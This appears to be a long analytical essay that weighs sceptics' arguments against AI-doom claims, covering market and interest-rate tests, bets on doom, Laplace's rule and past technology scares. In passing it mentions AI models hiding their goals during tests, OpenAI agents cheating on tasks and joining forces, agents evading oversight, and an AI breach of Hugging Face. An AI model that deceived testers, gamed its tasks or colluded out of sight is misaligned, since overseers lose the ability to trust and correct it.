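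This complaint is most serious where the doom argument involves deception. A believer can treat bad behaviour in a test as evidence that a model is misaligned, and good behaviour as evidence that it is hiding its goals until it is strong enough to act on them. Someone who reasoned like this about every test would hold an unfalsifiable belief.

A model's good behaviour is evidence that it is safe, unless a dangerous model would behave just as well. A dangerous model might do so in a test it can recognise as a test, so passing that kind of test, which is the easiest to run, is weak evidence. Researchers can get better evidence from tests that a model cannot tell apart from ordinary use, or by examining its internal workings. Premise 2, that AI may pursue goals nobody intended, is therefore testable.

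Believers also need to explain the warnings that have already failed. Scott Alexander tried to do so in an essay broadcast by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024). He imagined a doctor who warns a patient not to take 100 mg of an experimental drug because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. A cautious person who doesn't know where the danger begins has to start warning too early, and will be wrong several times before being right. This excuses some false alarms, but not an endless series, because each safe dose is good evidence that a similar dose is safe, though weaker evidence about one ten times larger.

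### "Radical agnosticism" and the safe uncertainty fallacy

Cowen's March 2023 essay first appeared on his blog, and The Free Press reprinted it in May as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). He argued that nobody is good at predicting even the medium-term results of a radical new technology, and gave the printing press as an example. When people predict a high risk of extinction, he wrote, "arguing back" on their terms is a mistake. He recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". He considered extinction by AI a "distant possibility", like every other imaginable future.

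Cowen also suggested that people become more pessimistic the longer they discuss the subject, because it is easier to describe destruction than to explain in advance how a complicated society will hold together. This is a fair warning about long chains of reasoning. He did not dismiss the problem, and had funded some alignment research through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

Alexander answered in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, posted on Astral Codex Ten. He defined the fallacy as inferring that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. In his example, astronomers see an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. People would have no idea what was going to happen, and they wouldn't find that reassuring.

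Alexander was unsure what the best version of Cowen's argument was, so he considered three. Cowen might have meant that new inventions have almost never threatened humanity, so the risk is low until someone proves otherwise. Alexander replied that a pessimist could choose a different set of past cases, such as the several times in human evolution when a more intelligent species replaced its predecessor, which would put the risk near 100 per cent. He thought Cowen needed an argument for choosing one set over the other and had not given one.

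Cowen may instead have meant that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, but those outcomes need not be equally likely. If we counted them as equally likely, anyone could make the starship seem less dangerous by thinking up more reasons for the aliens' visit. Many scenarios can also end in extinction, so extinction need not be improbable even if each scenario is.

Alexander's third guess was about the burden of proof, the idea that an unproved danger should be treated as having zero probability. He compared this to early advice on the coronavirus, when doctors said there was no evidence that it spread between people, although nobody had yet done the studies. He is right that a lack of proof doesn't settle how likely a danger is. Institutions assign the burden of proof according to which mistake they most want to avoid. Courts make prosecutors prove guilt, while drug regulators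 make companies prove safety. The evidence needed about AI should likewise depend on the measure someone proposes. A small chance of extinction would justify spending a few million dollars on alignment research, but a worldwide ban would need much stronger grounds. Cowen is therefore consistent in supporting alignment work while opposing a pause.

Alexander overreached when he said that, under total uncertainty, a statement should get a probability of 50 per cent. "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change little" cannot all have that probability. The probability depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, which was his own objection to counting scenarios. His better point was that anybody with a different number has to give reasons for it. His own estimate was 33 per cent, and he complained that Cowen's "distant possibility" could mean almost anything.

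Zvi Mowshowitz, who answered Cowen's essay passage by passage, disagreed that doom was one specific scenario among many. He thought good outcomes were the ones that required specific things to go right. Doom, in his view, followed more generally from creating systems that are smarter and faster than people, can copy themselves, and have been given a goal. Those systems would end up in control, and most of the things they might want would leave no place for people. He thought someone who watched early humans master fire could have predicted that they would dominate other animals, without foreseeing any of the details.

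This is the main dispute between Cowen and Mowshowitz, and agnosticism can't resolve it. Mowshowitz said that most possible minds would not share human values, but developers train models on human writing and reward behaviour that people like, rather than choosing a mind at random. Whether that training will still work on much more capable systems is an empirical question about premise 2, and answering it requires the technical detail that Cowen advised readers to ignore.

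Cowen anticipated the objection that nobody would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land. He replied that staying on the ground is not an option, because the long period of relative safety and slow technological change that Americans have enjoyed is ending anyway, and AI at least offers large benefits in return for the danger. Mowshowitz said that if everyone had to fly eventually, he would work on the plane's safety first. Cowen's reply would be a strong reason to accept a 1 per cent risk, but at Alexander's 33 per cent, most passengers would want the engineers to take longer.

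### The complaint about missing models

In a May 2023 column carried by the Minneapolis Star Tribune, Cowen argued that the public was about to trust the wrong experts on AI, as he thought it had during the pandemic. He accepted Geoffrey Hinton's knowledge of neural networks but asked who was an expert on how large numbers of AI systems would interact, and whether they would check one another as human institutions do. Answering that, he said, would take social science as well as computer science. He also found no systematic cost-benefit analysis in the AI debate, and contrasted it with the debate on the minimum wage, where economists at least have "broadly commensurable models and empirical studies". He concluded that the AI debate was "still largely about priors", meaning the beliefs people hold before they look at the evidence.

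The point about expertise is partly right. Premise 2 is about whether a trained system will do what its developers intended, and AI researchers are the obvious people to ask about that. Premises 3 and 4 also depend on armies, laboratories, companies and governments, and Hinton's judgement about these deserves less weight.

Cowen then stated his priors. He believed that decentralised societies are fairly robust, that the world has survived earlier technological upheavals, that rivalry between nations will never end, and that intellectuals easily talk themselves into doom. He said many critics assumed instead that future AIs would find it easy to coordinate. He admitted that the question of whose priors were more realistic "isn't quite answerable".

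The question was more answerable than Cowen thought, because people can observe whether AI systems restrain one another or join forces. OpenAI's cheating agents joined forces in the summer of 2026, which is one result against his expectation. But agents from the same company are the most likely to cooperate, so a better test would involve models from rival firms.

Economists had also done more modelling than Cowen suggested. In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner built a model in which a society can invest in consumption or in safety. On the best path, the risk of extinction rises while people are poor and falls as they grow richer and care more about staying alive. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies cost-benefit analysis directly to AI. It concludes that society invests far too little in safety research, but that the results are extremely sensitive to how much people dislike risk.

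These models are only a partial answer to Cowen. They show how much risk would be worth accepting for a given amount of growth, but they mostly assume the level of risk instead of deriving it from facts about AI. Nobody has a model that turns measurements of today's systems into a trustworthy probability of extinction, which is a good reason to distrust precise figures, including very low ones.

Cowen returned to the complaint in May 2024, in the column where he declared the AI safety movement dead. The Irish Times ran the column as *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024). He wrote that top scientists were not publishing models in *Science* or *Nature* that suggested AI would end the world. He added that Daron Acemoglu, a leading economist who had signed the pause letter, had just published a model in which AI raised world output only modestly.

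*Science* published a warning that month, by Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, that people could lose control of AI and that humanity could die out. But it was a policy article with no model, so Cowen's statement was literally correct. His use of Acemoglu is weaker, because a forecast of small economic effects is reassuring only if AI stays fairly weak, and Cowen said in the same paragraph that Acemoglu was probably underestimating AI. Acemoglu had also written a paper with Todd Lensman that recommended adopting potentially disastrous technologies gradually when adoption is hard to reverse.

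### Record share prices

The same column gives the simplest version of the market test. Cowen wrote that markets were "hitting new highs", which is "not what we would expect if the end of the world were nigh".

Share prices are a poor test of whether investors fear extinction. Suppose investors see a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone and a 90 per cent chance that it doubles the value of companies. A share now worth $100 would be worth $200 in the good case and nothing in the bad one, for an average of $180. If interest rates don't change, its price should rise by 80 per cent even though investors take the risk of extinction seriously.

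The best-known version of the market test uses interest rates instead of share prices. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish posted it online in January 2023 and expanded it that November in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). The paper explains that share prices are ambiguous because good AI would raise future profits while dangerous AI would threaten them. Even good AI could lower share prices, because higher interest rates make distant profits worth less today. Cowen knew the interest-rate argument, since his blog had excerpted the first version in *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023) and the three economists thanked him for his comments.

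A share index can also hide a lot of alarm. Early in 2026 the American S&P 500 was close to its record, but shares in software firms had fallen by a third from their peak because investors feared AI would ruin their business, according to the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*. Investors were paying attention to AI, but they feared that companies would lose customers, not that people would die.

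### Why extinction should raise interest rates

Chow and his colleagues argue that expecting either explosive growth or extinction should push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People have less need to save now if they expect to be much richer, or dead, in twenty years. If many people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract money.

In the simplest version, the real rate equals people's impatience plus a multiple of the growth they expect in consumption:

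r = ρ + g/σ

Here ρ is impatience, g is growth, and σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one time to another. The risk of extinction adds to ρ, because it gives people another reason to prefer money now. Chow and his colleagues set σ at 1, impatience at 1 per cent and growth at 1 per cent a year, which gives a real rate of 2 per cent. They noted this was close to actual rates in rich countries in 2023. Growth of 30 per cent a year, their benchmark for an AI boom, would give a real rate of 31 per cent.

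A 10 per cent risk over ten years corresponds to about 1.05 per cent a year, because a 98.95 per cent chance of surviving each year gives a 90 per cent chance of surviving all ten. At a real interest rate of 2 per cent, a bond that pays $100 in ten years sells for about $82 today. If there is a 10 per cent chance that nobody will be alive to collect, buyers should offer 10 per cent less, or about $74. At that price the bond yields 3.1 per cent. The other figures in the table are calculated the same way.

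| What investors expect | Yearly chance of extinction | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal growth, no extinction | 0 | 2% |
| 5% chance of extinction over 50 years | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 10% chance over ten years | 1.05% | 3.1% |
| 50% chance over ten years | 6.7% | about 9% |
| Growth of 30% a year, no extinction | 0 | 31% |

From 2023 to 2025 the yield on ten-year inflation-linked US government bonds stayed between about 1 and 2.5 per cent, so investors as a group were not expecting explosive growth or an even chance of death within a decade. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth had not shown up in interest rates.

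But the test can barely detect a 10 per cent risk. A risk that size would add one percentage point to the yield, which moved by more than that during 2023, while the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. In 2021 the yield was about minus 1 per cent. Nobody knows to the nearest point what it would be without AI, so nobody can tell whether it already reflects such a risk. The typical researcher's estimate in the AI Impacts survey, 5 per cent with no time limit, would be too small to detect. The market test is therefore strong evidence that investors disagree with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks extinction is nearly certain, but very weak evidence that they disagree with the typical researcher.

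Investors could also be wrong. In their first post, Chow and his colleagues left open whether transformative AI was more than 30 years away or markets were badly underestimating it. A trader who spots such a mistake can normally profit by correcting it. A trader who foresaw extinction could bet that interest rates would rise, but would benefit only if other investors came to agree early enough for the trader to spend the profits.

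### A falling yield has several explanations

Economists have also questioned whether powerful AI would raise interest rates at all. In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, excerpted by Marginal Revolution in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth jumps from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. AI enriches people who own shares, while the people who set the price of safe bonds expect to consume less and so are keen to save. The effect of extinction risk is less disputed. Chow and his colleagues found that a higher risk of death raised rates in every kind of model they considered. If good AI lowers rates and dangerous AI raises them, a calm bond market could reflect expectations of both.

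Andrews and Farboodi looked for the effect directly in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). The July 2026 version studies US government bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. At some maturities, yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

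In the paper's simplest model, the average release lowered either investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points or their expectation of growth by 0.049 points. An "extreme outcome" means either extinction or a world of unlimited plenty, because money saved for either would be useless. The total fall in the yearly chance would be implausibly large, though a sceptic might like the idea that each new model made investors less afraid of extinction. If the falls had lasted, 30 releases would have cut that chance by almost three percentage points. The real yield on ten-year bonds was only about 1.5 per cent when the period began, which left hardly any room for a fear that large.

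Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations, including Maresca's and the possibility that AI makes government debt safer by improving public finances. They report that a related study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields rose around releases of open models and fell around closed ones. The blog Marginal Revolution covered an earlier version of their work in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) and answered the title's question with "No". In the 2026 version Andrews and Farboodi leaned towards yes, because something about these releases was moving one of the world's largest markets, but neither answer shows whether investors expect to survive.

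### Cowen's challenge to bet on doom

In August 2026 Cowen turned from what investors in general believe to how people who fear doom invest their own savings. He thought they should in some way be short the market, meaning they should hold investments that gain when prices fall.

To short a stock, an investor usually borrows a share, sells it and hopes to buy it back for less. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to sell the share back or spend the profit. If AI causes a boom, the short seller loses heavily. The bet pays best if AI disappoints and the companies building it collapse, in which case premise 1 of the doom argument was wrong.

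The science writer Tom Chivers had replied in roughly this way, saying that shorting the market would be a terrible idea if AI boosted the economy enormously, as he expected, and pointless if it killed everyone. Cowen answered him in *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), a post on Marginal Revolution, by recommending "out of the money" put options, which give the holder the right to sell shares at a price well below today's. They are cheap, pay off only in a crash, and let the buyer keep the rest of a portfolio invested in case of a boom. He argued that many of the bad scenarios include visible catastrophes before everyone dies, which would give holders time to cash in. He suggested spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on the options, and thought the reason so few worriers did this was that they knew "deep down" that things wouldn't be so bad.

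Cowen's trade avoids the losses of ordinary shorting, but whether it is a good deal depends on the odds. Someone who sees a 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years, and thinks a crash would come first in half of those cases, would expect to collect in about one year out of 200. They would need a payout of about 200 times the price to break even. Ordinary crashes and AI disasters that people survive would improve the odds. The trade therefore suits someone who expects large, visible and mostly survivable disasters, and it is a poor test of whether someone believes in a sudden takeover.

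In *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen answered a critic who had told him that AIs would already control all infrastructure by the time any humans began to worry. Cowen pointed out that the critic was a human who was already worrying. He argued that if evidence of danger keeps mounting, through cyberattacks for instance, other people and the markets will notice too, and that a believer who thinks otherwise is claiming an "oracle-like" insight. This is a good reply to anyone who expects years of worsening incidents. It works less well against someone who worries because of a general argument and expects few incidents before a sudden takeover.

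He added that people who die suddenly lose nothing by having spent savings on puts. But they could have spent the money on a holiday or given it to a safety charity instead. A better way to bet on extinction is to take the money first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to return $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. That is a real interest rate of about 5.5 per cent a year. Some insiders have taken larger financial risks, as Daniel Kokotajlo did with his OpenAI shares.

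Matthew Yglesias, who writes the newsletter Slow Boring, answered Cowen on 10 September in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (2026). He summarised the case for concern as two claims, that AI will become transformative and that this carries a nontrivial chance of human extinction. Only the first matters much to an investor, he argued, whether the chance of extinction is 5 or 85 per cent. People worried about AI safety had accordingly advised him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, to get a job at Anthropic and be paid in stock, or to buy options that pay off if the whole market soars. For an investor, he wrote, the opposite of their view is that AI is "all a bubble".

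Cowen had tried to rule out this answer in August. He said long positions are easy bets because someone can be totally wrong and still earn a normal return. He is right that owning Nvidia doesn't distinguish people who fear AI from people who love it, which Yglesias called "a little embarrassing" for the worriers. But it does distinguish both groups from people who think AI is overrated. Anyone who put money on premise 1 when many columnists were dismissing it made a real bet. Betting on AI is also risky. Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling superhuman AI, later founded the hedge fund Situational Awareness, and Cowen noted in The Free Press that the fund lost $35 billion in two weeks of July 2026.

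A report published on the same day as Yglesias's reply weakens one of Cowen's assumptions. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked financial analysts how investors were taking the warnings from inside Anthropic. An analyst at the rating agency S&P said that the end of civilisation did not come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger, if anything, helped AI companies, because governments and businesses would have to spend more on AI to defend themselves. So evidence of danger may become public, as Cowen predicts, without making share prices fall. If investors don't ask about extinction, share prices contain little information about it.

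### What would change a reasonable person's mind?

The doom argument as a whole can't be tested before it is too late, but each premise predicts things that people can look for now. An observation supports a premise only to the extent that believers expected it more than sceptics did.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Seen by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Companies build AI more capable than humans | AI outperforms experts in field after field | Years of stagnation despite more computing power | Strong evidence for it |
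| 2. It may pursue goals nobody intended | Models evade oversight, and do so more as they improve | Misbehaviour becomes rarer in stronger models, even in tests they can't recognise | Agents have evaded oversight, but lasting goals of their own remain unproven |
| 3. It could gain the means to kill or disempower everyone, and have reason to | AI breaks into secure systems or runs laboratories unaided | The strongest models fail at this in realistic trials | AI can break into computer systems, but has shown no independent physical power |
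| 4. People fail to stop it in time | Companies miss or ignore warning signs | Companies catch and stop misbehaving systems early | Mixed |

Premise 1 has gained the most support. Scott Aaronson wrote in September 2026 that he no longer expected anyone to ever need him to prove a theorem. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes him asking whether the news of the past few weeks would have looked, twenty years earlier, like the start of a technological singularity, and answering "yes, absolutely". A columnist who had relied on AI staying weak should have changed position by then. Cowen never relied on that, so this evidence doesn't affect his main disagreement with the doomers.

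On premise 2, believers had predicted the kind of behaviour that OpenAI's agents showed in the summer of 2026. The evidence would have been much stronger if the agents had kept working towards some goal of their own after they no longer had any reason to cheat on their tasks. A sceptic can reasonably say that careless training produced the cheating and that better training will remove it. That is also a prediction, and it can be tested on the next few generations of models.

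The breach of Hugging Face makes premise 3 more likely, but breaking into a company's computers is much less than controlling a weapon or a laboratory. The breach is evidence both for and against premise 4. OpenAI failed to prevent the intrusion, but it halted testing for two weeks, and Anthropic withdrew its strongest models that June. These decisions show that people can still stop using a leading system when they choose to, although neither case involved an AI that was trying to stay switched on.

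## Do past technology scares show that this one is mistaken?

Nobody can test the whole doom argument in advance, so many sceptical columnists compare it with earlier warnings that did not come true. They seldom state their full reasoning, but it has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Past warnings of catastrophe were false.
2. The warning about AI resembles them.

Conclusion: the warning about AI is probably false.

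This reasoning makes sense when both premises hold. Someone who has heard twenty car alarms and never seen a thief can reasonably ignore the next one. But columnists have used history to make several different points, and some of their examples don't fit the argument.

### Lists of failed predictions

Bailey made the argument most directly, in *Reason*'s July 2023 issue, citing earlier predictions of disaster. In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at about three to one against humanity surviving the century, because of nuclear war. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. In 1970 S. Dillon Ripley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, expected 75 per cent of animal species to die out before 2000. In 2002 the geologist Colin Campbell predicted that oil production would peak around 2022 and that the consequences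 might include human extinction. Bailey concluded only that people should take fears about AI "with a grain of salt".

Only one of the four, Russell, was warning about a new technology. Ehrlich feared that food would run short and Campbell feared that oil would, and they were wrong largely because better crops and new drilling methods raised supply. They underestimated technology, so their errors are a poor reason to expect less from AI.

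James Lewis, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gave a similar list in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. It includes a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people, which Lewis counted as wrong because Covid-19 killed 7 million. That is roughly the official count, but the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the prediction was much closer to the truth than Lewis allowed.

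Cal Thomas used stranger examples in his September 2026 column, which Jewish World Review carried. Besides the hen in Leeds, he cited Harold Camping, a radio preacher who predicted the end of the world as many as 12 times, and a Taiwanese religious leader who expected God to appear on American television. These predictions have almost nothing in common with the doom argument except that they also foretell the end of the world. Thomas drew a mild conclusion, writing that "AI should be taken seriously" but that nuclear weapons seemed a greater threat. The Vindicator, an Ohio newspaper, ran the column under a headline that nearly reverses his conclusion, *Doomsday scenarios over AI should not be taken seriously* (2026).

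Toby Young wrote in The Spectator Australia that every new technology has brought "elite panic, from the printing press to television". That is an exaggeration, since some technologies, such as the dishwasher, frightened few people. He also mentioned Al Gore's prediction that Arctic summer ice would be gone by 2014. Gore's date was wrong, but the ice has shrunk a great deal since the 1970s, so a wrong date doesn't always mean the danger was imaginary.

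The *Wall Street Journal* columnist whose piece To Vima reprinted without a byline made a more careful comparison. Writing after OpenAI fired and rehired Sam Altman in November 2023, the columnist pointed out that humanity had survived the atom bomb, selective breeding, genetic engineering and its own pollution, adding "so far" in brackets. The columnist thought that if AI did threaten human survival, it would probably do so in combination with one of these older dangers. Having survived them without AI is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because it doesn't guarantee that we would survive, say, the bomb and AI together.

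### Cowen's printing press and Einstein's regret

Tyler Cowen used history differently in a May 2023 column carried by the Star Tribune. He was sceptical of arguments that, "if applied consistently", would also have held back the printing press or electricity. This is a good test of an argument, because a rule that would have forbidden printing is probably a bad one. The pause letter's condition that developers be confident of positive effects fails this test, because no early printer could have met it.

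The doom argument would not have justified stopping the printing press in 1450. It applies to a technology that is more capable than people and acts on its own goals, and a printing press has neither property.

Cowen's other example was Albert Einstein, who urged President Roosevelt in 1939 to build nuclear weapons and said in 1954 that the world would be better off without them. Cowen thought most Americans accept the trade-offs of the bomb, partly because it discourages leaders from starting major wars. He concluded that experts from other fields often judge a technology's effects better than its inventors do. He wanted readers to apply this to Geoffrey Hinton, who had begun to doubt whether he should have done his AI research.

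The example shows that an inventor's regret is no substitute for weighing costs and benefits. But it is awkward for a sceptic about AI doom, because the danger Einstein saw was real. Even Lewis, who dismissed fears about AI as nonsense, called nuclear weapons the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe. Cowen himself admitted that Einstein "may yet be proved right". If a nuclear war killed billions of people, most survivors would probably find the trade-offs unacceptable.

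### The Covid comparison

In the same column, Cowen warned against trusting the wrong experts, drawing on the pandemic, when he thought public health officials had put safety first and neglected trade-offs. His list of American failures includes long school closures and needless economic damage, but also botched testing and slow vaccination, which were failures to act fast enough. Covid may be a reason to trust experts less, but we can't infer from it whether the experts on AI are exaggerating the danger or understating it.

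Michael Lind made his Covid comparison in *UnHerd* on 24 September 2026, under the subheading "Rushed regulation is bad regulation". He described three ways to govern AI: existing law with modifications, self-regulation by the industry, and comprehensive new rules. He preferred the first, arguing that AI is a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce and defence, and that there is "no 'one' AI" to regulate. He was impressed that President Trump and Lina Khan, President Biden's competition regulator, seemed to agree with him.

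Khan agreed with Lind less than he suggested. In the post he quoted, she wanted to pursue "any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws". Lind's point about separate uses makes sense for a faulty medical device or a biased hiring program. It is weaker for frontier models, because a hospital, a bank and an army may all use the same one, and a flaw in its goals would then be present in all three. Courts also act mostly after someone has been hurt, which deters ordinary negligence but would be too late to prevent extinction.

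The comparison with Covid is more persuasive as a warning about governments. Roger Bate, who is not a newspaper columnist, argued in the Brownstone Institute essay *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* that states acting to prevent a catastrophe can relabel failures as necessities and use hypothetical harms to justify present controls. He thought Covid gave little reason to expect better from AI regulators. Someone could accept this and still think AI might kill everyone, just as critics of lockdowns could accept that the virus was deadly.

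The most famous Covid forecast also shows how hard it is to decide whether an alarm was false. *Into the Waves* (Recht, 2026) examines the report that Imperial College London published on 16 March 2020, which projected 510,000 British deaths if the government did nothing, 250,000 under moderate measures and 20,000 under a strict shutdown. Recht, a computer scientist, thought the report was closer to advocacy than to science, because its simulation had more than 900 parameters and almost all of them were unknown. But the lower death toll does not make the figure of 510,000 a false alarm, because Britain did take action. The projection of 20,000 was far too low, since more than 200,000 people in Britain eventually died of Covid, despite lockdowns and vaccines.

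### What twenty false alarms would prove

Suppose that there have been twenty warnings of catastrophe and that all of them were false. In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for cases like this, now called the rule of succession. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it happens next time is

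(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no true alarms in twenty, this gives 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent.

Laplace started by assuming that every possible rate of true alarms, from 0 to 100 per cent, was equally likely. Twenty false alarms in a row make high rates implausible. If half of all alarms were true, such a run would happen about once in a million times. But if one in ten were true, it would happen 12 per cent of the time, so that rate remains believable. Averaging the possible rates, weighted by how believable each remains, gives a 1 in 22 chance that the next alarm is true.

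This is close to the 5 per cent median in the AI Impacts survey of researchers. If twenty past scares were all false alarms, that is therefore strong evidence against Eliezer Yudkowsky's near-certainty but very little evidence against the typical researcher's estimate.

The 4.5 per cent figure depends on the starting assumption and on how many false alarms are counted. Laplace's rule gives the first alarm a 50 per cent chance of being true, which is far too high. Someone who started out believing that one alarm in a hundred is true, as firmly as if they had already seen a hundred cases, would put the next one at 1 in 120 after twenty false alarms. After a hundred false alarms, Laplace's rule gives 1 in 102. A sceptic can fairly argue for a number well below 4.5 per cent.

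Mueller (2026), a political scientist, complained in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* that people who predict a 10 per cent chance of doom within a decade can claim afterwards that they were 90 per cent right. That is true of a single forecast, but a group of forecasts is easier to check. If twenty independent warnings each claimed a 10 per cent chance, about two should have come true, and if none did, that would be weak evidence against them. But most of the people on the columnists' lists gave no probabilities and said flatly that the disaster was coming.

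### Which past cases should count?

Laplace's rule treats all the alarms as equally relevant. If they were, finding ten more failed religious prophecies in an archive would be a reason to think AI is safer. The estimate depends heavily on the reference class, which is the set of past cases used to make it.

One alternative is to count only specialists who warned of serious harm from something in their own field. Of the four examples here, two proved right. In 1974 two chemists warned correctly that gases in spray cans would damage the ozone layer. At about the same time, biologists worried about gene splicing, and no disaster followed. Nuclear physicists warned of a war that has not happened. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan said that the financial system could fail. Koonin and Atlas (2026), in *Covid, Climate and the ‘Consensus Trap’*, a guest article in the *Wall Street Journal*, recall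 that Lawrence Summers called Rajan's premise "slightly Luddite". The crash three years later proved Rajan right.

In the newsletter post *Will AI Destroy the World?*, the economist Miron argued that people consistently overestimate the harm from new technologies. His examples included Ken Olsen, a computer executive who saw no reason in 1977 for anyone to want a computer at home, and Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who called the internet overhyped in 1995. He also cited Paul Krugman's comparison of the internet to the fax machine and Steve Ballmer's dismissal of the iPhone. All four men wrongly predicted that a technology would not amount to much, and none of them predicted a catastrophe.

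| Reference class | Right so far | Chance that the next is right, by Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of doomsday | 0 of 20 | 4.5% |
| Specialists' warnings about their own field | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Dismissals of a new technology's importance | 0 of 4 | 17% |

The second and third rows are too weak to rely on. Their samples are tiny, memorable mistakes are easier to find than forgotten ones, and the specialists who were right had warned of damage that people could survive. The first row has similar faults. Columnists pick prophecies they already know failed, and the number twenty is only an illustration.

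The three rows also bear on different questions. The dismissals are relevant to premise 1 of the doom argument, that companies will build AI more capable than people, and they suggest that Young was rash in May 2026 to call such AI a long way off. The doomsday predictions are relevant to the argument's conclusion. The specialists' warnings are relevant to whether we should listen to people such as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio at all.

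The best way to choose between reference classes is to ask why the earlier predictions failed. The Leeds prophecy was false because the hen's owner had written on the eggs, and nobody has shown that warnings about AI rest on a similar fraud. Ehrlich was wrong because people had time to invent a solution, which is relevant to AI only if its dangers grow slowly. Answering such questions means examining the premises one by one, which the analogy was supposed to make unnecessary. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) looks for a common pattern behind fears of technological doom, but accepts that each prediction's reasoning deserves separate evaluation.

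### Nobody can record a true extinction alarm

If a past warning of human extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to record it. Any record of such warnings therefore contains none that came true, however dangerous the past was.

Suppose 1,000 planets each face twenty real dangers, and each danger has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction. About 122 planets would survive all twenty. Suppose another 1,000 planets each face twenty false alarms, so all of them survive. A newspaper columnist on any of the 1,122 surviving planets could truthfully write that every past prediction of extinction had been wrong.

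The record still has some value. A columnist who does not know which kind of planet he lives on can reason that 1,000 of the 1,122 surviving planets were never in danger. He should then be about 89 per cent confident that his planet is safe, and put the risk from the next alarm at roughly 1 per cent. Some philosophers disagree, arguing that he learns nothing from his survival because he could not have observed anything else. On that view, he should remain 50 per cent confident that his planet is safe, and put the risk from the next alarm at 5 per cent. The dispute is still open, though the first answer seems more natural, since a man who survives twenty rounds of Russian roulette has good reason to suspect that the gun is empty.

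The problem applies only to predictions of total extinction. A nuclear war that killed half of humanity would have left many survivors to record it, so the absence of such a war since 1945 is ordinary evidence. Most of the warnings on the columnists' lists, including those about famine and oil, were about disasters that some people would have survived.

### Alarms that people acted on

People prevented some disasters because they believed the warnings. After the chemists' warning of 1974, scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to phase out the gases responsible. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering. Someone who knew only that the predicted harm never fully arrived might mistake the warning for a false alarm, like the one about Halley's Comet.

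The year 2000 bug is harder to classify. Many computer programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on the day. Programmers fixed many systems that would have failed. But some countries that had prepared much less also had few problems, so some of the money was probably wasted.

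Nuclear war may belong here too. Mueller quoted the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who wrote in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war and that nothing could be done to prevent it. Mueller thought the peaceful end of the Cold War supported a *New York Times* editorial of September 2026, which said, "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to." If restraint prevented that war, the warnings were right about the danger even though the predicted war never happened. People had to take the danger seriously before they would decide on restraint.

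These cases give sceptics some support because they show that societies often respond in time, which counts against premise 4. Cowen's belief that decentralised societies are fairly robust rests on histories like these. But the ozone case was unusually easy, because the damage built up over decades, instruments could measure it, and manufacturers found affordable substitutes. AI companies have no substitute for more capable AI, and they earn more as it improves.

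### What researchers have found about technology panics

The psychologist Amy Orben examined why such fears recur in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). She began with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who studied hundreds of children in 1941 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Many parents today would rather their children listened to a radio play than used their phones. Orben found similar fears about writing in ancient Greece, novels in the eighteenth century, and later comic books, television, video games and social media.

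She described a cycle with four stages:

1. People become worried about a new technology, often blaming it for some wider change in society.
2. Politicians gain attention by sharing the worry, and ask scientists to find the answers.
3. Researchers start almost from nothing, because they have no theory that carries over from the previous technology.
4. Their results come too slowly to guide policy, and a newer technology takes over as the object of concern.

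This partly supports the columnists, because widespread alarm about new technology is so common that it is weak evidence of danger. But according to Orben, the fears usually fade because people's attention moves on, and seldom because research has settled the matter. A past fear may therefore have faded without being refuted.

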